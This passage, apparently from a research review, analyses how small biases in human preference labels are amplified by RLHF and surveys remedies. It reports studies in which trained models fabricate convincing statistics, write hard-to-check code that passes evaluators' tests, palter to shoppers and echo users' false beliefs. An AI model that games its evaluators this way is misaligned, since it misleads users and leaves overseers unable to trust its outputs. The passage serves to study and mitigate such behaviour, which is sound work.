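| Saved effort | More acceptance | Less acceptance | Less acceptance, because checking is easier |
| Rational trust | More acceptance only if haste makes the person's own judgement worse | No change, or more where the AI is the better judge | Less acceptance, because the expert's own judgement is better |

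The maze bonus result suggests that people overrelied on the AI to save effort, since they did so less when a right answer paid more, although the AI was no less accurate. But saving effort does not explain all overreliance. In the study by Si and colleagues, people who had both passages and an explanation spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, slightly longer than people who had only passages. Yet when ChatGPT was wrong, they were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for the passages group. With 16 people per group, that difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that an explanation can mislead people even when they take the time to read the evidence.

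Rational trust plausibly explains the behavior of people who saw only ChatGPT's explanations, since ChatGPT was right more often than they would have been alone. It explains the DeepMind raters' behavior less well. They were more accurate than the AI on the sentences it was unsure about, and one version of the help displayed its low confidence, but they still became less accurate when they saw its verdict and reasoning. They may not have known that they were the better judges of these sentences, and people can only trust a system rationally if they have some idea of how its accuracy compares with their own.

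The best evidence that people infer competence from explanations is that explanations can lead them to accept wrong answers more often than a recommendation alone does, as *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found. Bansal and colleagues saw the same tendency on two of their tasks, even though participants already knew the AI's confidence and got feedback after each answer. But the content of the explanations may have persuaded people by itself, as in the experiment by Danry and colleagues.

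Nearly all of these participants were lay people, so the effect of expertise remains largely untested. The practised DeepMind raters come closest to experts, and the AI's verdict and reasoning harmed them more clearly than they had harmed novices, contrary to all three predictions. None of the experiments varied how much time people had, so it is unclear how much more a rater would defer to an AI assistant if her employer cut her time per task, as happened to the rater who worked on Google's Gemini models.

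## How a bias in labels becomes a habit of the model

Most of the biases researchers have measured in preference labels are small. The OpenAssistant data, for example, tilts slightly against hedges. But developers use labels to train a model to write whatever scores well. If a cue adds a little to the score of every answer, the model can raise all its scores by using it in every answer.

### From a small bias to a large shift

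Suppose a rater compares answers A and B, and prefers A with probability

σ(d*q* + *b* × d*c*)

Here d*q* is how much better A is than B, and d*c* is 1 if only A contains the cue, -1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. As before, σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(-*x*)). The bias *b* is how much quality the cue is worth to the rater. If *b* is 0.2, she chooses the answer with the cue in 55% of pairs that are otherwise equal.

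A standard reward model uses the same function. It predicts that A will win with probability σ(*r* of A - *r* of B), where *r* is an answer's score. The scores that best fit this rater's labels are therefore

*r* = *q* + *b* × *c*

where *c* is 1 for an answer with the cue and 0 for one without. (Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.) This reward model predicts the rater correctly, but it rewards the cue along with the quality.

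In reinforcement learning, the developer then trains the language model to earn high scores, but subtracts a penalty of strength β for drifting away from the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies the probability that the starting model would write each answer by e^(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's score, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

For two equally good answers, only one of which has the cue, training multiplies the odds of the one with the cue by

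e^((*q* + *b*)/β) ÷ e^(*q*/β) = e^(*b*/β)

With *b* = 0.2 and β = 0.1, this is e², or about 7.4. If the starting model used the cue in 10% of its answers, the odds of the cue appearing were 1 to 9. Training raises them to 7.4 to 9, so the cue appears in about 45% of answers, although the raters were nearly indifferent to it.

The table gives the share of answers with the cue after training, again starting from 10%.

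| Raters prefer the answer with the cue | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% of the time | 14% | 20% | 36% |
| 55% of the time | 23% | 45% | 86% |
| 60% of the time | 46% | 86% | over 99% |

A developer who weakens the penalty to get better answers therefore also gets answers with more of the cue. Direct Preference Optimization skips the reward model but has the same problem, because it is designed to reach the same solution.

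Training amplifies quality in the same way. If raters recognise the better of two answers 73% of the time (d*q* = 1), then at β = 0.1 training multiplies the odds of the better one by about 22,000. A bias of 0.2 could not offset that, but it could outweigh a small difference in quality. If the answer with the cue is worse by 0.1, training still multiplies its odds relative to the better answer by 2.7.

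The cue matters most when raters cannot tell which answer is better. If a rater without medical training compares two answers that recommend different medication doses, the true difference in quality may have no effect on her choice. The fitted reward is then *b* × *c*, and training can raise it only by increasing the cue.

### Random error and shared bias

Raters also misread questions and click the wrong button. If a fifth of all labels are chosen at random, a 55% preference for the cue shows up as 54%, and an 80% preference for the better answer shows up as 74%. The random labels make both preferences look weaker, but they don't favour the cue.

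Collecting more labels reduces the effect of chance. With 100 comparisons between equally good answers, chance typically moves the cue's share of wins by about five percentage points in either direction, and with 10,000 by about half a point. If raters don't care about the cue, its share settles at 50%. If raters as a group slightly favor it, its share settles at, say, 55%, and extra labels only measure that bias more precisely.

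Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use the same odds formula to estimate the effect if distressing work changed what raters prefer. In their example, a fifth of the labels come from raters whose state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer. This raises the overall preference for such answers from 50% to 53% and their fitted reward by 0.12. At β = 0.1, that would multiply the odds of such answers by 3.3. They present this as a hypothesis and have no data from raters.

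They also distinguish shared bias from correlated errors. A shared bias remains even if every rater works independently. If raters' errors are also correlated, perhaps because they work for the same vendor under the same conditions, chance errors average out more slowly. For example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. Nobody has directly measured this correlation for preference labels, so 0.1 is only an illustration.

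### Where the formula may fail

The calculation assumes that *b* is the same for every rater and prompt, that the reward model fits the labels exactly, and that training reaches the ideal solution. It also assumes that the starting model sometimes uses the cue. If the cue appears in only one answer in a thousand, a 7.4-fold increase in the odds raises its share of answers to 0.7%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, drop the assumption that the bias is constant. Their main example is agreement with a user's false belief, but their results on training apply to any trait of an answer. They prove that training makes a trait more common when answers with that trait are overrepresented among high-reward answers.

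Weak training favors the kind of answer with the higher average reward, which may not be the kind raters chose more often. Suppose raters choose the answer with the cue 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. The answer with the cue then wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the reward model works in log-odds, where the one large loss outweighs the nine small wins, so answers with the cue get a slightly lower reward on average. Strong training can reverse the direction again, because a few answers with extremely high rewards come to dominate.

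Shapira and colleagues tested the predicted direction with public reward models. For each question where a user had suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. On those questions, keeping the highest-reward response from several that a model wrote led to more agreement, and the effect grew with the number of responses. On the other questions, it led to less agreement. These results support the direction the formula predicts, but not the size of the shift.

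Reward models can also learn a much stronger bias than the labels contain. The OpenAssistant reward model did this with its penalty on hedges, perhaps because few replies in its training data differed only in a hedge. A penalty that large would remove almost every hedge, even with cautious training.

### Features that earn a reward

To estimate *b* for real cues, researchers need to know which features of an answer predict raters' choices. Together, the 23 features in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (72%). These few readable features therefore captured most of what the reward model had learned.

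In the researchers' chart of effects, "authoritative" ranks just below agreement with the user's beliefs and above "truthful", while "better evidentially supported" is near the bottom. They warn that the exact ranking depends on how they ran the analysis. Still, it gives some support to the idea that raters reward sounding authoritative more than they reward evidence.

The largest effects were about six percentage points, which corresponds to a *b* of 0.24. At β = 0.1, a feature with that effect would go from appearing in 10% of answers to 55%. However, GPT-4 labeled which answer in each pair was more authoritative, and it may have chosen answers that were better in ways the other features did not measure, in which case part of the measured effect is due to quality.

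The same researchers tested how the reward model for Claude 2 affected sycophancy when they used it to train a model or select answers. As reinforcement learning went on, the model more often tailored its feedback to what users liked and repeated their mistakes. But when the researchers had a model write up to 32 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest, two of their three kinds of sycophancy became less common. In a harder test, the reward model chose among 4,096 answers to each common misconception, all from a model told to agree with the user. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers still endorsed the falsehood, compared with about 25% when a judge that always preferred the truth chose instead.

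Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues examined reward models directly in *SEAL* (2025). They used GPT-4 Turbo to tag the texts in Anthropic's data for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were qualities the developers wanted. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were ones a reward model might pick up by accident. The researchers then estimated how much each feature added to the score from an OpenAssistant reward model, before and after it was trained on these data.

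Training had a large effect on how the reward model scored harmlessness, the intended quality. Before training, harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text, other features being equal, and afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher. Eloquence added 1.40 points before training and 0.81 after. Under the logistic formula, a difference of 0.81 gives a predicted 69% chance that raters will choose the eloquent text. That is a large bias if eloquence is only a cue, but eloquent answers may also be better in ways the 19 features didn't capture.

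The fall from 1.40 to 0.81 suggests that Anthropic's labels weakened a bias toward eloquence that the reward model had learned from earlier training data. The later model also gave lower scores to text that presented itself as human, which fits the finding that raters tend to prefer less human-like answers.

Even after training, the reward model disagreed with the human label on 26% of pairs. Some of these labels may have been mistakes, since GPT-4 agreed with the human label only 34% of the time on pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after training. But Revel and colleagues found that rewriting answers in a more positive tone often made disagreements worse, so the reward model responds to tone. They did not test adding or removing a rationale.

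### Training against a judge who cannot check

The formula predicts that if raters can't check an answer, training will make it more persuasive without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported evidence of this. They had a version of Llama 2 answer questions about long stories by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. They then trained it with one of two reward models, one that had learned from people's judgements of such arguments and another that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena.

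35 experienced readers judged answers from the models before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. They could read the story, but it was about 5,000 tokens long and they had only three minutes. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one.

Wen and colleagues also ran a programming version. They rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests that came with each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

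| | Reading, reward from judged arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong judgements | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positives | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

People approved more of the models' answers after training, but the answers were correct barely more often. The false positive rates cover only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training. Most evaluators in each version made more errors after training, so the increase was not due to a few gullible people. The evaluators did not seem to try less hard. Readers used their full three minutes before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

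The model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and some arguments began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, the arguments stayed consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. One reader accepted a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it, but the model had made up the statistics.

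In programming, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, yet evaluators could more easily tell it was wrong.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards only for correct answers. Correctness improved, and false positives rose much less than with the original rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

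### The dispute over the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this work and found serious faults in the code. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the reward models in the reading experiment were never given the story, so they scored each argument about it using only the question, the two options and the argument itself.

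The language model received the story, but the code cut it to fewer than 500 tokens. According to GPT-4o, about 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to settle the question. After Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Even before reinforcement learning, Wen's published model had answered "B" 88.5% of the time.

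Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with the general reward model. This time they gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1 (which can process much longer texts), and had the model give its argument before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49%, about chance, to 72%. When they removed the story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement.

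Chandna and colleagues conclude that much of the misleading behaviour was an artefact of an unrealistic set-up. The original paper's first author replied that people in an earlier experiment, whose judgements trained one of the reward models, had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those people had other aids for checking an argument, and that the paper never discusses the choice. A table in the paper's appendix does leave the story out of the reward models' inputs, but it also leaves it out of the language model's inputs, so readers could not have learned from it what each model was given.

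The critique is limited because it reran only one of the three versions and included no human judges. The model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody knows whether people would find those wrong answers more convincing than before.

Chandna and colleagues also define reward hacking narrowly, as a rise in reward while accuracy falls. They did not see this in the run without the story, but accuracy stayed near chance there while the reward apparently still rose. Wen and colleagues described a similar pattern, in which approval rose with little gain in correctness. By contrast, rewarding correct answers improved accuracy in the reading task, presumably with the same shortened stories, so the missing text was probably not the only obstacle.

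The programming result is less affected. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this version. But a program contains no stated rationale, so the result is about incomplete checking, not how raters read reasons.

The faults make the reading experiment a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF misleads people, but a fairly clear example of training with a judge that cannot check the arguments. The reward models had no story to compare an argument with, so they could respond only to how it sounded. The language model usually could not work out the answer, so it could improve its score only through the argument. The arguments refined by this training also convinced people who had the story but no time to read it.

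A developer can fix such a fault by giving the reward model the missing text. That doesn't help if the raters couldn't judge, as with the medication doses, because a reward model given everything they saw will still learn to reward the explanation.

### Satisfaction and misleading claims

Customers who can't inspect a product are in much the same position. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI shop assistant that helps users choose products. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. The user asks for a feature but sees only the prices. The assistant has more information, and the researchers varied whether that information listed the feature as present in the cheapest product, listed it as absent, or left it out.

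The study compared models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed the product had the feature.

| Feature in the assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not listed | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the model's claims followed its beliefs less closely, though it did not seem to have become confused about the facts. Liang and colleagues estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it gave in a multiple-choice question, then calculated the correlation between those beliefs and its claims. Their index of indifference to truth is 1 minus the absolute value of that correlation, so it is 0 when claims depend entirely on beliefs and 1 when they are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285.

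The researchers also used an AI judge to check for four kinds of misleading language. Three of these were empty rhetoric (fluent wording with no substance), paltering (using true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks), and weasel words (vague qualifiers, as in "studies suggest it may help").

| Increase after RLHF | Shopping | Other assistant roles | Political questions |
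|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8% | +9.4% | +6.1% |
| Paltering | +57.8% | +7.9% | +4.1% |
| Weasel words | +26.8% | +9.9% | +9.8% |
| Unverified claims | +55.6% | +9.4% | +4.2% |

The increases outside shopping were much smaller, so the habit carried over only partly to other subjects. The categories are also hard to apply. People who labelled the same texts barely agreed (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 means chance-level agreement), although the AI judge matched the majority label in 70% to 90% of cases.

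Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of language reduced the benefit people got from their purchases. Empty rhetoric had no significant effect before or after RLHF, while paltering reduced the benefit by 0.49 before RLHF and by 0.89 afterwards. If that pattern holds more widely, developers should worry more about accurate reasons that leave out what matters than about empty phrases that raters like. A rater could check each stated reason, find it true, and still choose the misleading answer.

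The models came from *RLHS* (2025), an earlier project by several of the same researchers, which traces the problem to when people give feedback. Evaluators who judged an answer right after reading it rewarded encouraging claims. When evaluators first saw a simulated outcome of the advice, the resulting models served users better and still satisfied them. In terms of the formula, the outcome let evaluators see quality that the answer alone did not show.

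### Habits that begin before preference training

If preference training amplified biases as strongly as the formula allows, the resulting habits should be much more common after this training than before it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for such a jump in sycophancy. They used three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. Most developers first train a model to predict ordinary text, then fine-tune it on example answers, and then use preference data.

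By the end of the second stage, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they would be after preference training. Across three models and three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In the other five, sycophancy fell or stayed the same.

The largest increase was in how often Tülu 3 agreed with users' opinions, which went from 84.8% to 92.0%. Odds are a fairer measure here because a rate that high can't rise much further, and the odds of agreement roughly doubled. In the other three cases, the odds rose by a factor of 1.15 to 1.4. All four factors are well below the 7.4 in the worked example.

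The preference data contained the bias. Yang and colleagues identified a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponds to sycophancy, and the preferred answers lay further along it than the rejected ones in all three cases. But the models did not reliably become more sycophantic. Training may have stopped well short of the ideal solution, or other qualities that the preference data rewarded, such as accuracy, may have worked against sycophancy.

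This evidence limits how much we can blame on preference labels, but it does not rule them out as a cause. Other language models, which had already gone through preference training, wrote a sizeable part of the example answers used in the second stage. A model trained on those answers could therefore pick up a habit that another company's raters had encouraged, before it was trained on any preference labels itself. Yang and colleagues could not trace this because the companies do not publish how they trained those models.

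They also measured only sycophancy. Nobody seems to have counted how often models state reasons, hedge or express certainty at each stage of training. The model versions that Yang and colleagues used are public, so researchers could give each one the same questions and compare the answers from before and after preference training.

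## Protocols for reducing the bias

A developer can try to reduce the bias during rating by changing what raters see or what they have to judge. Afterwards, it can discard some labels, give them less weight or correct the reward model. Most changes to the rater's task come from research on decision aids, in which people use AI advice to make their own choices, so their effect on preference labels is uncertain. Researchers have tested the later corrections on preference data and reward models, but in several of these tests a program or an AI judge produced the labels.

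### Changing what raters see

The simplest remedy is to hide rationales from raters. If software removed the rationale from the bedroom pair, both replies would read "in the bedroom" and the rater could record a tie. If one reply said "bedroom" and the other "car", she would have to compare the two places herself. Palta and colleagues found that the gap between people's ratings of right and wrong answers was much larger without favourable rationales than with them, so hiding rationales might make labels more accurate, at least for everyday questions. But their raters judged single answers rather than pairs, and nobody seems to have collected preference labels for the same pairs with and without rationales.

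Even if hiding explanations reduces the bias, raters who never see an explanation cannot reward a good one, so a model trained on their labels would not learn to explain itself well. The developer would need a second set of labels to train that skill.

Hedges and the word "I" are harder to remove because they are part of the sentence. In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) asked 350 people to rewrite AI outputs to sound less human, and added the edits to a list of suggestions from earlier papers. One edit often changes several things. Deleting "I'm sorry", for example, removes an emotion, sympathy for the user and the impression of a self. Only five of 11 earlier papers that suggested changes to a system's wording had tested whether the changes made it seem less human-like.

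A developer could also show the rationale only after the rater has recorded a judgement. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this procedure and two similar ones, which it calls cognitive forcing functions because they push people to think before following advice. Participants saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested a replacement but misidentified the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button. The table shows how often the 199 people in the analysis picked the right ingredient to remove.

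| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice shown later or on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forcing lowered accuracy by about five points on the meals the AI got right. The three procedures did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that deciding first is better than waiting.

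Participants also found the forcing versions more complex. When the AI was wrong, these versions significantly improved the complete decision, including the choice of replacement, only among people who enjoy effortful thinking. A developer who hires raters for speed may hire few such people.

Preference labelling has an advantage over meal planning here, because the developer can keep the rater's first judgement as the label. The developer can also record a second judgement after the rater reads the rationale. The share of judgements that change from right to wrong would show how much harm the rationale does, though two judgements take longer than one.

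Showing raters arguments on both sides has worked less well. It lowered ratings of correct answers by about 0.7 points in the study by Palta and colleagues. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, it made people more accurate when ChatGPT's usual explanation was wrong but less accurate when that explanation was right. Jain and colleagues gave one group of raters two AI outputs with opposing verdicts. These raters did about as well as unaided ones whether the AI was right or wrong, so the second output seems to have removed both the harm and the benefit of the first. Jain and colleagues suggest that the raters may have ignored the arguments.

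Showing raters evidence is better than showing them a rationale. Si and colleagues and Jain and colleagues both found that evidence misled people less than an AI's reasoning did, though reading passages took longer. Search results without quotations made no difference to the raters in Jain and colleagues' study, perhaps because the raters then had to find the relevant passage themselves.

### Changing what raters judge

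A single overall score can hide factual errors. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error and another give overall scores. Refusals lowered the overall scores most, and factual errors lowered them much less. A separate label for correctness, which Coyne recommends, is therefore worth collecting.

Asking about factual errors separately does not guarantee that raters will ignore a text's tone. Crowdworkers who answered yes or no to whether a text contained factual errors still missed more errors in assertive texts. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, several examples and knowledgeable, trained annotators, but did not test whether these help.

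Raters could also score each answer alone, so that an answer without a rationale doesn't look worse beside one that has one. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs from Anthropic's preference data, both by scoring the answers separately and by comparing them. Students agreed with each other about equally well in both formats (kappa 0.38 for separate scores and 0.40 for comparisons), so neither was clearly more reliable.

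The formats produced different labels. A student's direct comparison matched the preference implied by her own separate scores only 60% of the time. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format, but in 12% of cases the student reversed her choice. Ordinary inconsistency may explain many of these reversals, but the study couldn't measure it because no student judged the same pair twice in the same format. Dsouza and Kovatchev also did not test which format is less sensitive to cues.

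Training could address the bias directly. A trainer would show a rater two answers that make the same claim, one hedged and one not, ask which is more likely to be correct, and then explain that both are equally likely to be. Nobody seems to have tested this on preference labels. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) gives some indirect support. In its experiments, mostly on tasks with a sequence of decisions, training people to judge by a chosen rule made their preferences fit that rule better. Rewording the question had significant effects only for some rules in some settings.

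Such training could lead raters to ignore an informative hedge when two answers disagree, because they have learned from matched pairs that hedges never matter. Similarly, in the game with Marvin, participants who had seen five confident wrong answers kept making worse decisions after his wording had become reliable.

Experts cost more than lay raters, but adding lay raters cannot correct an error they all share. More time should help raters who have something to check and know how to check it, but doubling the time per task from 15 to 30 minutes halves the number of labels a developer gets for the same wages. There is little evidence that using experts or allowing more time reduces the bias. In the study by Jain and colleagues, practice did not protect raters from being misled by the AI's full output, and none of these experiments compared raters who had more time to check answers with those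 who had less.

### Filtering and weighting labels

A developer that already has its labels can try to remove the unreliable ones. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) look for people who give very different ratings to the same or nearly the same item. One participant in PRISM rated a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

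In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters rated harm about 13 points lower than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Filtering raters by consistency can therefore change what a model learns from the data, as well as reduce noise.

The new verdicts are not necessarily better. A person who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the limits of the scale may explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models. They found that raters' backgrounds and personalities did not usefully predict who would be inconsistent, so a developer could not screen for inconsistency when hiring. The developer would have to pay raters to rate some items more than once, although a small set might be enough.

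Filtering is also poorly suited to this bias. A rater who always prefers the answer with a rationale is consistent, so she would pass. A test with reworded items would catch her only if the rewording added or removed the rationale.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep every label but give suspicious ones less weight. They replace the σ(*d*) of an ordinary reward model, where *d* is the difference between the two answers' scores, with σ(*w* × *d*), and give each label its own weight:

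*w* = σ(*k* × (*θ* - *D*))

*D* is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that the label reflects a cognitive bias. *θ* is the value of *D* at which a label loses half its weight, and *k* controls how sharply the weight falls around that value. With *θ* = 0.5 and *k* = 10, a label with a 30% chance of being biased gets a weight of 0.88, and one with a 70% chance gets 0.12. The more trustworthy label counts about seven times as much, so it can outweigh three of the less trustworthy ones.

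They tested the method on questions that tend to trigger well-known reasoning errors. The researchers simulated biased labels, without human raters, by marking the typical error as preferred three times out of four. Before training, the language model Mistral 7B gave the right answer 42.4% of the time. Ordinary training on these labels reduced this to 1.8%, while training with the weights raised it to 67.6%.

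The improvement depended on how well the AI judge recognised each kind of error. Accuracy was over 80 points higher than with ordinary training for the 21 kinds that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but at most one point higher for the four that it could hardly recognise.

Raters' trust in rationales is probably one of the harder biases to detect. When a rater chooses the answer with a rationale, the label doesn't show whether she checked the rationale and found it sound or was swayed by its presence. AI judges may not be reliable detectors either, since rationales raised their ratings more than they raised people's, and hedges lowered their ratings even when they could check the answer.

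Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for one possible source of shared bias, the raters' condition while they work. Preference datasets rarely record what a rater saw earlier, how long she had been working or whether she had a break. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would therefore look for traces in finished models, such as how early an answer offers emotional validation and how much of the answer the validation takes up. They have published the plan but no results. A developer with access to work records could test this more directly by checking whether raters favour confident answers more at the end of a shift than at the start.

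### Correcting the reward model

Reward models often exaggerate small biases in the labels, and a developer can correct this without hiring raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* describes a method for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The researchers took preference pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it. They then added the new pairs to the training data with the original winner still marked as better, so that in these pairs the feature appears only in the losing answer.

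A test of the method compared the reward models' choices with the majority vote of three people on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. The models' choices differed from the majority vote on 39.4% of pairs before the extra training and 32.5% after. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Scores on a general benchmark hardly changed.

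The two increases show how the method can overcorrect. The reward models had already favoured lists about as much as people did, and flattery less. But the extra pairs taught them to penalise these features, because the feature always appeared in the losing answer. A developer who wants a reward model to ignore a cue could add the cue to winning answers as often as to losing ones, so that it no longer predicts which answer won.

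The method also corrects the reward model's bias more than the raters' bias. Across the five features, people slightly disfavoured the versions with more of the feature (an average correlation of -0.12), while the reward model favoured them (+0.36). If raters themselves overvalue rationales, matching their preferences is the wrong goal, and the developer needs a separate way to check which answers are right.

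Some cues deserve a reward in one case and a penalty in another. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied one such cue, numerical statements of confidence such as "Confidence: 9". When they attached random numbers to answers, reward models consistently preferred the higher number, even on answers that had lost the original comparison.

They tested two corrections. One retrains the reward model on the chosen and rejected answers from each pair, each in a high-confidence and a low-confidence version. The model learns to score the high-confidence version higher if the answer was chosen and lower if it was rejected. Fein and colleagues recommend nearly the same order for hedges, but based on whether the answer is right rather than whether it was chosen.

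The other correction leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during reinforcement learning:

adjusted reward = *r* + 2 × (*r* - average) × (*s* - 0.5)

Here *r* is the answer's score without the statement of confidence, and *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The average is a running average of recent scores. Suppose it is 2. An answer that scores 3 gets an adjusted score of 3.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 2.2 if it states 10%. An answer that scores 1 gets 0.2 at 90% confidence and 1.8 at 10%.

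In tests of two language models on six sets of questions, both corrections brought stated confidence closer to accuracy than ordinary RLHF did, with little or no loss of accuracy. For Llama 3 on school arithmetic problems, the retrained reward model reduced the average gap between the two by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points.

However, neither correction takes into account which answers are right. If raters chose a wrong answer because it sounded confident, retraining on the four versions would reward the model for expressing confidence in that answer. Leng and colleagues also tested only confidence stated as numbers, so the results may not carry over to phrases such as "I'm not sure, but".

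### Rating after the consequences

In *RLHS*, the evaluator judges advice only after seeing its outcome. For example, a shopper who needs an 8K television follows the assistant's recommendation and then learns whether the television has that resolution. A language model simulates this outcome without seeing what the assistant said, so the assistant cannot raise its rating by making the outcome sound better than it is.

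An AI model provided the 10,000 comparisons used for training, but the final test used 200 human participants. Each shopped with one of two assistants, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after the outcome.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Participants' rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
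| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the two assistants almost equally until they learned the outcome. A rater who labels an answer as soon as she has read it doesn't know the outcome either, and reading more carefully might not help her.

The method works best when the outcome is definite and easy to simulate. To simulate the result of a medication dose, the developer would need a model that can predict the dose's effects, and could then use that model to check the answer directly. The researchers acknowledge that advice whose effects unfold over several stages would need more elaborate simulations.

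### When a cue deserves its weight

The main objection to these remedies is that reasons and hedges often carry real information. With the models tested by Zhou and colleagues, a rater who could not check two conflicting answers would be right about 71% of the time if she picked the confident one. If the developer removed the hedge and the expression of certainty, she would have to guess, and would be right only 50% of the time.

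Other hedges, such as those based on GPT-4.1's own uncertainty in the puzzle experiment, are nearly useless to readers. A fixed rule to hide or penalise hedges would therefore suit some models and not others.

Whether to hide rationales depends partly on the rater. A bad rationale can expose a wrong answer to a rater who can spot the mistake, as when people rejected answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. Hiding the rationale from an expert might therefore remove her best evidence.

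Raters' preference for explanations may also be what the developer wanted to measure. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it can be paternalistic to let an AI system reinterpret what people chose. They defend their method by saying they apply it only where psychologists have shown that people reason badly. That defence is much weaker for rationales, because considering a stated reason is often sensible.

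The bias can still do harm, because raters may give an informative cue too much weight. But a developer should measure how a cue affects its own preference labels before removing that cue.

### A two-by-two audit

An experiment can provide that measurement by varying cue and correctness separately. The developer starts with questions whose answers specialists have verified. For each question, it prepares a right and a wrong answer, each with and without a rationale. Raters compare a right answer with a wrong one, and the developer randomly decides which of the two, if either, has a rationale. No rater sees the same question twice, and the order of the answers is random.

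Some of the questions should be too hard for the raters to check, such as ones about medication doses, because raters who already know the answer have little need for the cue. The two versions of each answer should differ only in the cue. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses a procedure that helps with this. A model adds the feature to an answer and then rewrites the result without it, so that both versions are rewrites. To rule out length bias, the developer can pad the version without the cue with a sentence that only restates the question.

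Suppose raters choose the right answer this often:

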